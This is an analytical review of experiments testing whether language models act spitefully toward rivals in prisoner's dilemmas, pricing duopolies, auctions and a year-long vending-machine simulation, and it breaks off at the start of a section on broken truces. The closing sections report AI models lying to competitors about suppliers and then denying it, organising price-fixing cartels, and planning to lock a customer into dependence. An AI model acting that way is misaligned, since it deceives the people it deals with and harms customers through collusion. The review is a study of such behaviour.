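*The Name of the Game* (Liberman, Samuels and Ross, 2004) reports the best-known experiment on labels, in which American college students and Israeli pilots played several rounds of a prisoner's dilemma called either the "Wall Street Game" or the "Community Game". Players cooperated more in the "Community Game", both in the first round and overall. The name affected their choices far more than people who tried to predict those choices had expected, and players' reputations did not predict who cooperated.

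A game's name might change how much players care about each other, or only what they expect each other to do. In *Social Framing Effects in Leadership* (2020), people contributed more under the Wall Street name, the reverse of the earlier result. The difference disappeared once the researchers controlled for players' expectations. In *Framing effects in the prisoner's dilemma but not in the dictator game*, Goerg, Rand and Walkowitz found that describing the choice as giving or as taking had an effect only in the prisoner's dilemma. This makes sense if wording works by changing expectations, since a dictator doesn't need to predict anyone's behaviour. But *Accounting for preferences and beliefs in social framing effects*, which measured attitudes and expectations separately, found that both helped to predict contributions to a common pot.

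Expectations about the other player can't fully explain why a game's description changes language models' choices. In the Federal Reserve study, the currency disguise changed models' offers even though the other player couldn't reduce the models' payoff.

### "Competing against another participant"

The clearest test of how a label changes language models' choices is in Engel, Grossmann and Ockenfels (2024), *Integrating Machine Behavior into Human Subject Experiments*. Pairs of GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 models played ten rounds of a prisoner's dilemma. A neutral prompt described the model as being together with another participant, a second described the two as having a joint enemy, and a third used the words "you are competing against another participant".

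| Share of cooperative choices | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 97.0% | 99.5% | 74.3% |
| Joint enemy | 86.0% | 75.6% | 76.8% |
| Competition | 76.6% | 41.2% | 57.3% |

The human figures come from an earlier single-round experiment, so the comparison is rough. Still, the competitive label lowered GPT-4's cooperation by 58 percentage points, compared with 17 points for people. The joint-enemy result is more puzzling, because GPT-4 cooperated 24 points less than usual with a partner who shared its enemy, while people cooperated about as much as usual. GPT-4 may have responded to the hostile word more than to the relationship the sentence described.

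These results do not show spite, because players could defect to earn more for themselves. In each round, two cooperators earned 20 each and two defectors earned 8 each. If only one player defected, the defector earned 28 and the other earned nothing. Defecting therefore raised a player's own earnings by 8 and lowered the other's by 20, whatever the other did.

In a single round, a player with linear preferences cooperates only if s is below −0.4, which means valuing each unit the other receives at more than 0.4 of a unit of their own. A label that moved s from −0.5 to −0.3 would end this player's cooperation, even though the player would still value the other's gains. Selfish and spiteful players defect under either label, so their choices in this game don't show which of the two they are.

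A competitive label could also cause the drop in cooperation by changing what players expect of each other, even if their attitudes stay the same. In a one-round game where both players choose at once, a player whose envy and guilt parameters are both 0.5 cooperates only if they think the other is more than about 79% likely to cooperate. If the label lowered that estimate from 90% to 70%, the player would switch from cooperating to defecting.

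Over ten rounds, two players who always cooperated would earn 200 each, while two who always defected would earn 80 each. The competitive label therefore left both GPT-4 players worse off. But two players can both defect because they don't trust each other, without either wanting the other to lose.

The label also mattered less when the model's partner was a person. In those games the joint-enemy wording produced the most cooperation, and the wording did not significantly affect the human players. Engel and colleagues suggest that playing against a machine is a strong cue that may outweigh the rest of the description.

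The researchers deliberately gave the models no goal. They argue that telling a model to maximise its payoff would test its ability to calculate rather than show how it behaves under different descriptions of the game. That is a good reason in a study of labels, but the models may still have taken "competing" as an instruction to win.

### Friends, businesses and enemies

Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues estimate that setting a game among friends instead of in a business meeting raised cooperation by 30.7 percentage points. They ran no models themselves but reconstructed cooperation rates from charts that Lorè and Heydari had published, then shrank the differences by 30% to keep the estimate conservative. Without the shrinkage, the average difference is about 44 points.

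The models behind this average responded very differently. In the prisoner's dilemma, GPT-4 never cooperated under the business description and cooperated 98.7% of the time under the friendly one. GPT-3.5's cooperation rate rose only from 8.7% to 32.3%. The comparison had no neutral version, so these figures don't show whether the business description made the models less cooperative or the friendly one made them more cooperative.

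*Framing the Game* (Robinson and Burden, 2025) did include a neutral relationship. Llama 3.3 wrote the stories, which had the structure of a prisoner's dilemma between allies, enemies or neutral acquaintances. GPT-4o cooperated in 72% of the stories about allies, 61% of those about neutral parties and 44% of those about enemies. Llama 3.3's cooperation rates followed the same order but were closer together, at 54%, 49% and 40%.

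The stories described the payoffs in words, such as frustration for one side and a short-term gain in reputation for the other. A story about enemies might therefore imply different consequences from one about allies, and an enemy is also a less trustworthy partner.

Other details of the setting could affect choices even more than the relationship between the parties. When the parties were allies in fifth-century politics, GPT-4o cooperated 98% of the time if the story was set in the real world but only 37% if it was set in an imaginary one. Models that recognised a story as a prisoner's dilemma still varied just as much in their choices.

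### Labels that come with a goal

Teo tested neutral, cooperative and competitive wording on the Qwen 2.5 models in a public goods game without punishment. Competitive wording had no significant overall effect, because smaller models contributed more to the pot than they did under cooperative wording, while larger models contributed less. In the regression for first-round contributions, the interaction between competitive wording and size was −0.041, with a 95% confidence interval of −0.055 to −0.027. Teo concludes that only the larger models understood the framing.

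The larger models may have understood the competitive prompt as an instruction to maximise their own earnings. It calls the other players "your rivals", but it also describes the model as competing "to earn the most tokens for yourself" and asks it to choose while "aiming to maximise your own earnings". The neutral prompt sets no goal. Each token put in the pot leaves the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off that round, so a model that tries to maximise its earnings has an obvious reason to contribute less. The competitive prompt also asks how much to keep and how much to put in the pot, while the neutral one asks only how much to put in.

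This test therefore can't separate the effect of the word "rivals" from that of the goal. Keeping the goal but replacing "rivals" with "participants" would separate the two effects.

A similar problem affects an experiment that made a game sound less competitive. *Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (Yao, Chen and Zhang, 2026) reports that agents based on Google's Gemini Pro cooperated when they had several rounds and were told that the game was not zero-sum, so one side's gain need not be the other's loss. In one of the games, agents bid for shares of a resource and pay what they bid. Suppose the whole resource is worth 2 to each of two agents. If each maximizes only its own profit, both bid 0.5 and earn 0.5 each. If both bid 0.1, they still split the resource equally but earn 0.9 each.

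The prompt that produced cooperation contained much more than a remark about zero-sum games. It also included an explanation that everyone would gain if all the agents cut their bids by the same factor, the goal of establishing low bids, and advice to match low bids and punish high ones. The agents followed this plan and approached the best joint outcome. When one agent bid 0.1 and the other bid 0.2, the higher bidder took twice as much of the resource. The lower bidder stayed at 0.1, reasoning that its own profit had still risen from 0.50 to 0.566. An agent that cared about finishing ahead would have objected to the smaller share, but this one had been prompted to be patient.

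The uncooperative version is more informative about spite. Its prompt told each agent to maximise its profit in the current round only, and the agents settled on the selfish bids. In the two-agent example, agents with a spite weight of s would each bid 0.5 × (1 + s), because a higher bid also reduces the other's share. At s = 1, they would each bid 1 and earn nothing. Yao and colleagues report no such overbidding, so the agents do not seem to have acted spitefully without being told to.

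However, their explanation of the results does not allow for hostility. They describe each agent's choices with a formula that gives the other agents' payoffs a weight, θ (theta), which is equivalent to a spite weight of −θ. Their update rule lowers θ towards zero when an opponent bids too high but never makes it negative, so an agent in their model can stop caring about others but cannot start wanting them to lose.

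### Assigned characters

Assigning a character is the most direct way to change a model's attitude, and even early models responded to it. In *The machine psychology of cooperation*, Phelps and Russell (2025) gave GPT-3.5 roles such as "a fiercely competitive athlete, driven by the desire to win at any cost". In a six-round prisoner's dilemma, the competitive characters cooperated 34% of the time, compared with 41% for selfish characters and 56% for a control group. In a dictator game, the competitive characters gave away 3% on average, the selfish characters 5% and the control group 18%.

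Phelps and Russell expected the competitive characters to prioritise minimising their partner's payoff, but the characters had little chance to show this in either game. A dictator who gives nothing already does the most harm the game allows. In the prisoner's dilemma, the small gap between competitive and selfish characters is in the expected direction, since a selfish player may cooperate to keep a partner cooperating, whereas a player who only wants to finish ahead gains nothing from a series of ties. But the competitive group also included a trader who "prioritizes personal gain", which is closer to selfishness than to rivalry.

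*Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation improves behavioural alignment* (2026) used a more exact description of attitudes. To measure social value orientation, researchers have a person make six choices, each from nine ways of allocating points to themselves and someone else. They average the points for each side and calculate an angle:

angle = arctan((average for other − 50) / (average for self − 50))

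An angle above 57.15° counts as altruistic, one from 22.45° to 57.15° as cooperative, one from −12.04° to 22.45° as individualistic, and one below −12.04° as competitive.

The lower boundary, −12.04°, is a useful test of spite because a player can get a competitive score only by giving up points to reduce the other person's. On five of the six items, the player loses no points by choosing the option that leaves the other person with the least. On the sixth, the options run from (100, 50) to (85, 15), with the player's points first. A player who takes (100, 50) there and leaves the other person as little as possible on the other five items scores about −7.8°. To score below −12.04°, a player must move at least as far as (91, 28) on the sixth item, giving up 9 points to take away 22. A player with a spite weight above 0.5 would go all the way to (85, 15).

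The study measured eight models, including GPT-5.4, Gemma 4 and two versions of Qwen 3.5, without assigning them an attitude. Their average angles all lay between about 8° and 37°, well outside the competitive range. This held whether the models chose for themselves or predicted a person's choice, and in whichever order the options appeared. These results make general spite unlikely in the newer models tested, although an average can hide occasional competitive choices. The prompts called the other player a "participant", so the results don't show how the models would choose if the prompts used "rival" instead.

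The researchers then told the models to imitate real people's attitudes. Each prompt listed one person's six choices, stated the resulting angle and category, and told the model to act accordingly. The models played a centipede game, in which two players take turns choosing whether to pass or to stop and take 75% of a growing sum. Models assigned higher angles generally stopped less often, as more prosocial people do, and the models' choices moved closer to the human results.

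Selfishness alone could also explain why a model stops early. Stopping on the first turn gives the player 30 and the other player 10. If the player passes and the other stops at once, the player gets only 20 and the other gets 60. A model whose choices closely match people's may still not understand the game. GPT-5.4 Mini matched people most closely in one version of the game, but it passed the comprehension test less than a quarter of the time.

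Willis, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, asked GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for a repeated prisoner's dilemma. They turned the strategies into programs that played matches of 1,000 rounds. Neutral strategies cooperated with cooperative ones in nearly every round, so neither model was hostile by default.

The aggressive strategies hurt both sides. When two of GPT-4o's cooperative strategies met, each earned about 3.00 points a round. When an aggressive strategy replaced one of them, it earned 2.09, a drop of 0.91, and its cooperative opponent earned 1.55, a drop of 1.45. Claude's aggressive strategies did worse. They earned 1.42, only 0.01 more than their cooperative opponents and less than half of the 2.99 that two cooperative strategies would each have earned.

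The models had instructions to be aggressive, so the strategies that look spiteful over a whole match, especially GPT-4o's, may have been attempts to exploit opponents who then retaliated. When Willis and colleagues asked the models to criticise and rewrite their strategies, the aggressive ones gave up less payoff. GPT-4o's revised strategies earned 2.57 against cooperative opponents, who earned 2.53, so the revision failed if its aim was to widen the lead.

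Claude's strategies frequently compared its running total with the opponent's, while GPT-4o's did not. These comparisons could have been meant to keep Claude ahead, or only to detect an opponent taking advantage. Claude also often refused to write an aggressive strategy when the story was about academic scientists deciding whether to share findings. It stopped refusing when the researchers changed the setting to commercial engineering, so a game's description can also affect which roles a model is willing to play.

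### Changing the words around a costly choice

To test whether competitive wording makes a model spiteful, researchers would need to let it harm another player at its own expense and vary only the wording. Four of the nine tests in the table offer no such choice, and most of the others vary more than the wording.

| Study | What the prompts changed | Could a model pay to harm the other player? |
|---|---|---|
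| Engel and colleagues | Label | No, only withhold help |
| Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues | Label | Yes, in one of four games |
| Robinson and Burden | Relationship and setting | No, only withhold help |
| Teo, contributions | Label and goal | No, only withhold help |
| Teo, punishment | Name of the sanction | Yes |
| Yao and colleagues | Goal, time horizon and advice | Yes, by overbidding |
| Phelps and Russell | Character | No, only withhold help |
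| *Conditioning LLMs on Social Value Orientation* | Character | Yes, in the test of attitudes |
| Willis and colleagues | Character | Only over a whole match |

The data that Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues used include a game called Prisoner's Delight, in which a player earns more by cooperating, whatever the other player does, and the other player benefits too. Refusing to cooperate therefore lowers both players' payoffs. GPT-4 never refused, whether the game was described as business or as a game between friends. Llama 2 refused in 14% of the business games and in none of the games between friends. GPT-3.5 refused in 81% of the business games and 57% of the games between friends.

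Confusion is the most likely explanation for GPT-3.5's choices. It cooperated in fewer than 20% of the business games of every type, even though the best choice differed between types. Llama 2's choices varied much more with the payoffs, so its result is the closest these studies come to showing a model lower its own payoff to harm the other player because of the label alone. That result rests on 42 out of 300 choices by an old model, a count estimated from a chart, and some of those choices could also be mistakes.

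Teo comes closest to a deliberate test, by giving the same sanction four different names. It reports how much players contributed under each name, but not how much they paid to reduce one another's earnings. None of the names presented the other players as rivals. The underlying data, which Teo offers on request, should show whether the models spent more on a "punishment" than on a "deduction".

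## Pricing and bidding against rivals

A greedy firm and a hostile one may both cut prices or expand output at a rival's expense, so we need to know how their behavior would differ before we can call a language model that manages a firm hostile.

### When hostility pays

Suppose two firms sell the same product. Each chooses how much to produce, the price is 100 minus their total output, and each unit costs 10 to make. The table shows the outcome when each firm chooses the output that best serves its goal, given what the other produces.

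| Firm A maximises | Firm B maximises | Output (A, B) | Price | Profit (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Profit | Profit | 30, 30 | 40 | 900, 900 |
| Relative profit | Relative profit | 45, 45 | 10 | 0, 0 |
| Relative profit | Profit | 45, 22.5 | 32.5 | 1,012.5, 506.25 |

When two firms each try to earn more than the other, both end up with no profit. The difference between their profits is the margin per unit times the difference between their outputs, so as long as the price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. Both firms therefore expand output until the price falls to cost.

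Amir, Evstigneev and Zhitlukhin (2025), in *Contest vs. Competition in Cournot Duopoly*, prove a general version of this result. Two managers compete for a fixed bonus, which goes to the one with the higher profit. The only output that a rival can never beat is half the total at which price equals cost. They call this outcome Schaffer's paradox, after Schaffer's 1988 and 1989 papers. The paradox is milder when the products differ. If each unit of a rival's output lowered a firm's price by 0.8 instead of 1, two firms maximising relative profit would earn 405 each, compared with about 1,033 each if both maximised their own profit.

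The case in the last row of the table makes spite harder to identify. A firm that maximises relative profit produces 45 whatever its rival does, and a profit-maximising rival does best to cut back to 22.5. The hostile firm then earns 1,012.5, more than the 900 it would earn if both firms maximised their own profit. Harm to a rival therefore does not prove that a firm has sacrificed profit. A purely selfish firm would also choose 45 if it could commit to its output before its rival chose.

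Aggressive output is profitable here only because the rival responds by producing less. If the rival kept producing 30, the price would fall to 25, and the firm producing 45 would earn 675 while the rival earned 450. Compared with ordinary rivalry, the firm would lose 225 and the rival 450. If the rival then cut back to 22.5, the firm would earn 112.5 more than under ordinary rivalry in each later period and recover its loss after two. The first period would look like spite if viewed alone, although the whole sequence is profitable.

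### What high prices rule out

Most experiments with language models have them set prices rather than output. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024), two GPT-4 agents each priced a product for 300 periods. The products were similar but not identical, so an agent that charged slightly more than its rival kept some of its customers. Each unit cost 1 to make.

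Two prices serve as benchmarks in this market. At the competitive price, about 1.47, neither firm can raise its current profit by changing only its own price. The monopoly price, about 1.93, would give the two firms the highest combined profit.

Spite would push prices below the competitive level. With the demand formula from this experiment, two firms with the same spite weight s would settle on a margin m that satisfies

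m × (1 − (1 − s) × q) = 0.25

where q is the share of potential buyers that each firm serves. When s is 0, this gives the competitive price. When s is 1, the margin is 0.25, so two relative maximisers would both charge 1.25 and earn a little over half of the competitive profit.

Fish and colleagues had GPT-4 agents set prices under one of two prompts, both of which made long-run profit the top priority. One prompt repeated the importance of profit, while the other mentioned that a lower price usually sells more. The agents ended up pricing above the competitive level under both prompts, and substantially higher under the first.

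One reason may be that the agents were trying to avoid price wars. Of the 239 sentences in their written plans that mentioned a price war, 221 were closer in meaning to avoiding one than to starting one. To test whether such plans affected prices, the researchers reset the simulation to an earlier period and replaced an agent's plan with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The agent then charged substantially more. The main results also held with GPT-5.2, a much newer model.

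Sustained high prices are good evidence against relative-profit maximisation. When two firms care only about the gap between their profits, any gain for one is a loss for the other, so they have no reason to keep prices high together. If one charged 1.93, the other should undercut it. Retaliation would not deter the undercutting firm, because it doesn't care about its own profit level and could always return to 1.25 and be sure of at least a tie.

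### Lower prices in newer models

*EconEvals* (Fish, Shephard and colleagues, 2026) turns this experiment into a standard test of collusion versus competition. The researchers paired copies of each of seven models and averaged their prices over the last 50 of 300 periods. An average at or below the competitive price scores 0, and one at or above the monopoly price scores 1. To check competence, the researchers also gave each model three attempts to find the most profitable price with no competitor.

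| Model | Score | Competence check |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.71 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.32 | 3 of 3 |
| GPT-5 | 0.04 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.42 | 3 of 3 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 0.14 | 3 of 3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.46 | 2 of 3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.29 | 0 of 3 |

Scores fell from older to newer models at all three developers. A firm that maximises its profit one period at a time would score 0, so the decline doesn't necessarily show growing hostility.

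The test can't distinguish that firm from a spiteful one because it scores every price below the competitive level as 0. Without this floor, two relative maximisers would score about −0.49. GPT-5's average of 0.04 probably means that it priced close to the competitive level, but it could have priced below that level in some runs. The average price in each run would show whether it did.

GPT-5's low score may also be a poor guide to how its successors behave. Fish and colleagues note that GPT-5.2 priced more collusively in the other experiment, where it used more reasoning and a different agent design.

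### Low prices without a visible rival

The information an agent receives can change its prices as much as its motives might. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026) ran the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, in several arrangements in *How language model agents reshape price competition*. In their main market, the products were identical and every buyer chose the cheaper one. Each unit cost the seller 0.10, and buyers would pay at most 0.36.

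In the first arrangement, the agent set a price every period after reading a full list of past prices, including its rival's. In the second, it made a decision only every 25 or 50 periods, after seeing a summary of its own sales and profits but not its rival's prices. It assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices, and a program used those probabilities to draw each period's price.

When two agents of the first kind met, prices stayed high and buyers kept 15% of the gains from trade, compared with 95% when two agents of the second kind met and prices fell close to cost.

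These low prices are poor evidence of hostility, since the agents could not see what their rival charged or earned. Bichler and colleagues also built a simple algorithm that imitates the 25-period agent. It favours recently profitable prices, raises its price cautiously, and keeps much of its previous behaviour. It has no information about the rival's payoff, yet it reproduced the agent's final prices with an average error of only 0.02.

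A market for identical products can't separate selfish firms from relative maximisers, which try to maximise their profit relative to a rival's. Two selfish firms could settle on any of the three lowest prices allowed, up to 0.126, and two relative maximisers could settle on either of the lowest two. The lowest price allowed was 0.10, so no agent could sell at a loss to hurt its rival.

The researchers also ran the agents in a market like the one used for GPT-4, where spite and self-interest lead to different prices. The first arrangement produced prices near the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's price or summarising the history roughly halved the gap between the agents' prices and the competitive price. With the complete 50-period arrangement, the agents' prices were only 13% of the way from the competitive price to the monopoly price, at about 1.53. This is well above the 1.25 that two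 relative maximisers would charge.

Models may also miss the competitive price because they trade badly. In *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (Struski, Swistak and colleagues, 2026), 11 buyers and 11 sellers were told to maximise their profits and made offers to one another. Theory predicts six trades a round at $2.00. GPT-5.4 averaged between 2.2 and 3.8 trades a round, largely because its agents kept improving their own offers by a cent instead of accepting someone else's. Each missed trade left both sides with less money, as a spiteful choice would, but the agents seem to have been holding out for a better deal.

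### How agents respond to undercutting

A firm that has just lost customers to a cheaper rival has a reason and an opportunity to retaliate. Bichler and colleagues paired an agent that saw the full price history with one that saw a summary and also decided every period. When each could see the other's prices, the first agent charged the maximum, 0.36, throughout the last 100 periods. The second charged the same price two thirds of the time. In the remaining periods it charged one step less and took every customer. The first agent never cut its price in response, although it earned only 34% of the profit.

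An agent that cared about finishing ahead would not have tolerated this. Envy doesn't explain it either, because cutting its price would have won back customers and closed the gap.

When the second agent could not see the first agent's prices, the first agent did respond. It periodically cut its price below the second agent's to regain customers, then returned to a high price. These cuts were profitable in themselves, so hostility isn't needed to explain them.

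Agents with the full history did not always keep their prices high when undercut. One played against a conventional learning algorithm that priced one or two steps below it. After about 200 periods, the agent abandoned its high price, and both prices fell to about 0.19. The algorithm still earned 71% of the profit over the whole run. In three-firm markets that mixed the two kinds of agent, prices fell close to cost. When four agents with the full history competed, all of them eventually charged the maximum.

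All of these results come from single runs, so they show what can happen, not how often.

*Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) provides better-replicated evidence, with 20 runs of 200 periods for each combination of models. Four firms sold similar products, and each firm's prices were set by an inexpensive model with little or no reasoning: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano or a DeepSeek model. Lee prompted the models to seek the highest cumulative profit over the long run.

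When all four firms used the same model, Claude captured 79% of the extra profit available from monopoly pricing, Gemini 72% and DeepSeek 24%. GPT-5 nano captured none because its prices drifted above even the monopoly level and drove buyers out of the market, so its result does not indicate fierce competition.

In the mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest price while other models charged a few cents less. Once prices had settled, Gemini lowered its price only about one time in five when a rival newly undercut it, so it earned less than Claude and DeepSeek. This behavior is hard to reconcile with a strong dislike of earning less than rivals, though a model that uses little reasoning may just be slow to react.

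The firms that undercut Gemini were not necessarily hostile either, because undercutting can raise a firm's own profit. If three firms charge the monopoly price of 2.05 and the fourth cuts its price to 1.50, the fourth firm's profit rises from 0.20 to 0.34 and each rival's falls to 0.08.

Bichler and colleagues found a similar pattern when their 25-period agent competed with four conventional learning algorithms. The agent earned 71% to 72% of the combined profit, mostly by undercutting algorithms that were slow to lower their prices, as a profit-seeking firm would.

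### A test for predation

Predation differs from ordinary undercutting because the firm gives up profit it could have kept. In *Algorithmic Predation*, Pieroth, Petersen and Bichler (2025) study when this can be worthwhile. In their model, three firms set prices over four rounds. Customers move gradually towards cheaper firms, and a firm leaves the market once no customer would pay enough to cover its unit cost.

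They compare each firm's profits with what it would earn if nobody could leave:

predatory incentive = extra profit after a rival leaves − profit given up before

The first term includes only rounds where the firm earns more than in the comparison, and the second includes only rounds where it earns less. A positive total means that driving the rival out was profitable.

The researchers trained reinforcement learning algorithms, which learn by trial and error, to play the game. Two firms had a unit cost of 0.8, and the third firm's cost varied. In one example, the third firm had a unit cost of 0.51. It began by charging slightly more than its cost and forced one rival out by the third round. The two remaining firms then raised their prices.

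The algorithms were rewarded only for their own profit, so predation can emerge even when hurting a rival brings no reward in itself. A check confirmed that no firm could have gained much by changing its strategy while the others kept theirs. The early price cuts sometimes saved customers more than the later increases cost them.

A spiteful firm would give up profit even if it could never recover the money. But a negative predatory incentive does not prove spite, because a greedy firm may misjudge how long its rival will last. A test for spite has to vary the prospect of recovery and see whether the firm's behaviour changes.

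The output example from the start of this section would work well for this. Suppose a model is told to maximise its own profit, its rival is a program that always produces 30, and this is the last round. A selfish model would produce 30. A model with spite weight s would produce 30 + 15s, giving up 225s² of its own profit to reduce its rival's profit by 450s. At s = 0.5, it would produce 37.5 and give up about 56 to reduce its rival's profit by 225.

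Both firms earn 900 if the model produces 30, so envy would not lead it to produce more. The size of any increase above 30 would measure the spite weight directly, as long as the model had first shown it could calculate the profits.

In a second version, many rounds would remain and the rival would leave if it earned too little. A model that expanded only in this version would be investing in a future monopoly, while one that expanded in both versions would be spiteful.

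No published study appears to have tested language models for predation in this way, and the pricing experiments are a poor substitute. Lee's firms could sell below cost but not leave the market. The prompt also left the number of rounds unknown, so even a costly price cut could have been an attempt to influence rivals' later prices. Broken price agreements between simulated vending businesses are hard to interpret for the same reason.

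### Bidding above value

In a second-price auction, such as the Vickrey auction in Affonso's comparison, a bidder can raise the price a winning rival pays by bidding above their own value for the item. The bidder risks winning and paying more than the item is worth to them.

A spiteful bidder accepts some of this risk. Suppose an item is worth between 0 and 49 to each of three bidders, with every value equally likely, and the other two bid exactly what it is worth to them. A bidder with spite weight s and value v should then bid

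v + (49 − v) × s/(1 + s)

At s = 0.25, a bidder who values the item at 20 would bid 25.8. A selfish bidder would bid 20.

*LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders* (Shah, Zhu and colleagues, 2024) used these values to compare five models with people in earlier experiments. Each model was told to maximise its expected profit, and it bid in a single auction against copies of itself. In the human experiment the paper cites, 67% of bids were above the bidder's value, 27% were equal to it and 6% were below it.

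Most of the models that deviated from bidding their value bid too low. Ignoring bids within 2% of value, 81% of GPT-4o's bids were too low, as were 94% of Llama 3 8B's and all of Gemini 2.0 Flash's. GPT-5 mini made only one bid outside that margin. Claude 3.5 Haiku was the exception, with about two thirds of its deviating bids above value.

Bidding too low is the opposite of spite, because the bidder may miss a profitable purchase and, if it comes second, lets the winner pay less. GPT-5 mini's accuracy is even stronger evidence against spite, because a spite weight of only 0.05 would have pushed its bids outside the 2% margin whenever the item was worth less than about 34.

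The models' bids in first-price auctions, where winners pay what they bid, also don't fit a fixed spite weight. A bidder should bid below value to leave room for a profit, though a spiteful one would bid higher to stop a rival from winning. GPT-4o and Gemini usually bid more than the theory recommends for a selfish bidder, which is consistent with spite, but they bid too little in second-price auctions. A habit of bidding slightly below value in both auctions would explain both errors.

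Confusion about the rules seems a more likely explanation for Claude 3.5 Haiku's high bids than spite, because it did not overbid consistently. When the bidders' values tended to rise and fall together, 70% of its bids that differed from its value were below it. It also bid closer to value when the prompt described the second-price auction as a rising clock, with each bid as the price at which the bidder would drop out, even though the payoffs were the same.

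People's high bids don't prove spite either, since a bidder may think a higher bid improves the chance of winning at little cost. The model results are also limited, because all the models except GPT-5 mini are older and all were told to maximise expected profit in a single auction. They might bid differently against a named rival they expected to meet again.

If a newer model did bid above value, experimenters could test whether spite was the reason by selling it the item at a randomly drawn price whenever its bid was at least that high. Its bid would then affect no one else, so a spiteful bidder would stop overbidding, while one that had misunderstood the rules might well continue.

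## Rival-directed conduct in year-long business simulations

In Andon Labs' Vending-Bench Arena, several models each run a vending machine at the same location for a simulated year. They can email one another, trade stock and send money, and Andon Labs scores each separately. This gives them many more ways to help or hurt one another than most pricing experiments, where a firm can affect its rivals only through its price.

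The Arena is a version of a single-player test. According to the test's web page, Andon Labs' *Vending-Bench 2*, a model starts with $500 and can search the internet, email suppliers and move stock from storage to the vending machine. Sales depend on the price, the weather, the season and the day of the week. The machine costs $2 a day, and a model that fails to pay for more than ten days in a row is eliminated. Some suppliers try to exploit the model or go out of business, and unhappy customers ask for refunds. A full simulated year takes between 3,000 and 6,000 messages.

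### The goal in the prompt

Accounts of the models' goal differ. *Клод Опус 5 став "безжальним", керуючи торговельним автоматом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, describes it as earning more money than the other models. Retail Systems' *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* mentions both maximising profit and winning the competition.

Andon Labs' single-player prompt tells the model to maximise its profits and bank balance, and that it will be "judged solely on your bank account balance" after a year. The company's description of the Arena mentions price wars and trade between agents, but no prize for finishing first. Andon Labs' *Opus 4.8 on Vending-Bench* (2026) describes winning the benchmark as maximising the money balance over time.

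Each model's goal in the Arena is therefore probably to increase its own balance, and "more than the other models" is probably a journalist's summary of the contest. This is uncertain because none of these descriptions quotes the Arena's prompt. If models were told to beat the others, relative payoff would be an assigned goal.

Seeking the highest balance and seeking the biggest lead over a competitor can lead to opposite choices. Suppose a competitor has run out of chocolate bars and offers $1.60 each for bars that cost the model $1.00. The competitor can resell them for $2.50, so each bar earns the model $0.60 and the competitor $0.90. The model should accept if its goal is the highest balance, provided the competitor's sales don't replace its own, but refuse if its goal is the biggest lead, because the competitor gains more from each bar.

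### Profiting from a rival's weakness

Tangermann, in *AIs Controlling Vending Machines Start Cartel After Being Told to Maximize Profits*, reports that Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model from early 2026, sold KitKats and Snickers to desperate competitors at a considerable markup. The model exploited their shortage, but a competitor would normally buy only if it expected to do better than with an empty machine. A model strongly inclined to hurt its rivals would have left them without stock.

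Opus 4.6 also deliberately sent competitors to expensive suppliers, and denied it several simulated months later. This was more hostile, and clearly rival-directed, because the bad advice could benefit the model only by affecting its competitors. But giving it cost the model no money. If the model pays $1.50 for a drink and a competitor pays $2.00, the model can charge $1.90, which the competitor can't match without losing money. Both a greedy model and a spiteful one would therefore have a reason to give the advice.

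Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, engaged in practices such as using their control over supplies to dictate a competitor's prices. Claude Fable 5 had a similar plan for a dependent wholesale customer, describing "an opportunity to profit while locking him into a dependent relationship". Such an arrangement could earn the model a profit on each wholesale order and stop a competitor from undercutting it.

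Opus 4.8, released shortly before Fable 5, had dropped these tactics. Andon Labs found no deception or power-seeking of the earlier kind in its runs, only price-fixing, and less of that than before. Opus 4.8 also earned less than its predecessors, but this is weak evidence that hostile tactics raise profits, because the model also wired roughly thirty times more money to fraudulent wholesalers than Opus 4.7 did, often left its machine mostly empty, and kept the price of a Coke well above its competitors' even after sales stopped.

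Other results also suggest that a model can win without such tactics. Blockchain.News' *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Andon Labs’ Vending‑Bench Arena* (2026) reports that GPT-5.5 beat Opus 4.7 in the Arena in April 2026. It describes GPT-5.5's tactics as clean, relying on a post by Sam Altman, the head of the company that makes the model. Andon Labs later gave a similar account, writing that GPT-5.5 quoted true prices to suppliers. Fable 5 schemed but finished behind both GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8.

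### Cartels

In a cartel, competitors agree to keep prices high, so they gain together at their customers' expense. Opus 4.6 organised one that raised the price of bottled water to $3. Opus 4.8 agreed to another and raised its prices for the main drinks by about 34%.

In the five Arena runs with Fable 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, Fable 5 started every cartel. Opus 4.8 accepted invitations to collude, while GPT-5.5 never did. Before one proposal, Fable 5 reasoned that it and a competitor were "both getting squeezed by penny wars". A player who wanted the competitor to lose would have no reason to help it out of a price war. Joining a cartel, like setting high prices in the pricing experiments, is good evidence that a model is not trying to maximise its relative payoff, unless it plans to break the agreement.

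Fable 5 may have colluded more than Opus 4.8 partly because it sent about six times as many emails to other agents. However, Andon Labs found that Fable 5 sent emails about coordination at more than double Opus 4.8's rate even after adjusting for volume. In the company's other business simulations, Fable 5 formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs and Opus 4.8 in 4 of 12. If both models were equally inclined to collude, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in ten.

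### Broken truces

The best-known Arena games took place in July 2026, between Claude Opus 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3. The models competed under human pseudonyms, which hid their identities from one another but not the fact that they were all AI models. They could also write to a "management" address, but every complaint got an acknowledgement and no intervention.

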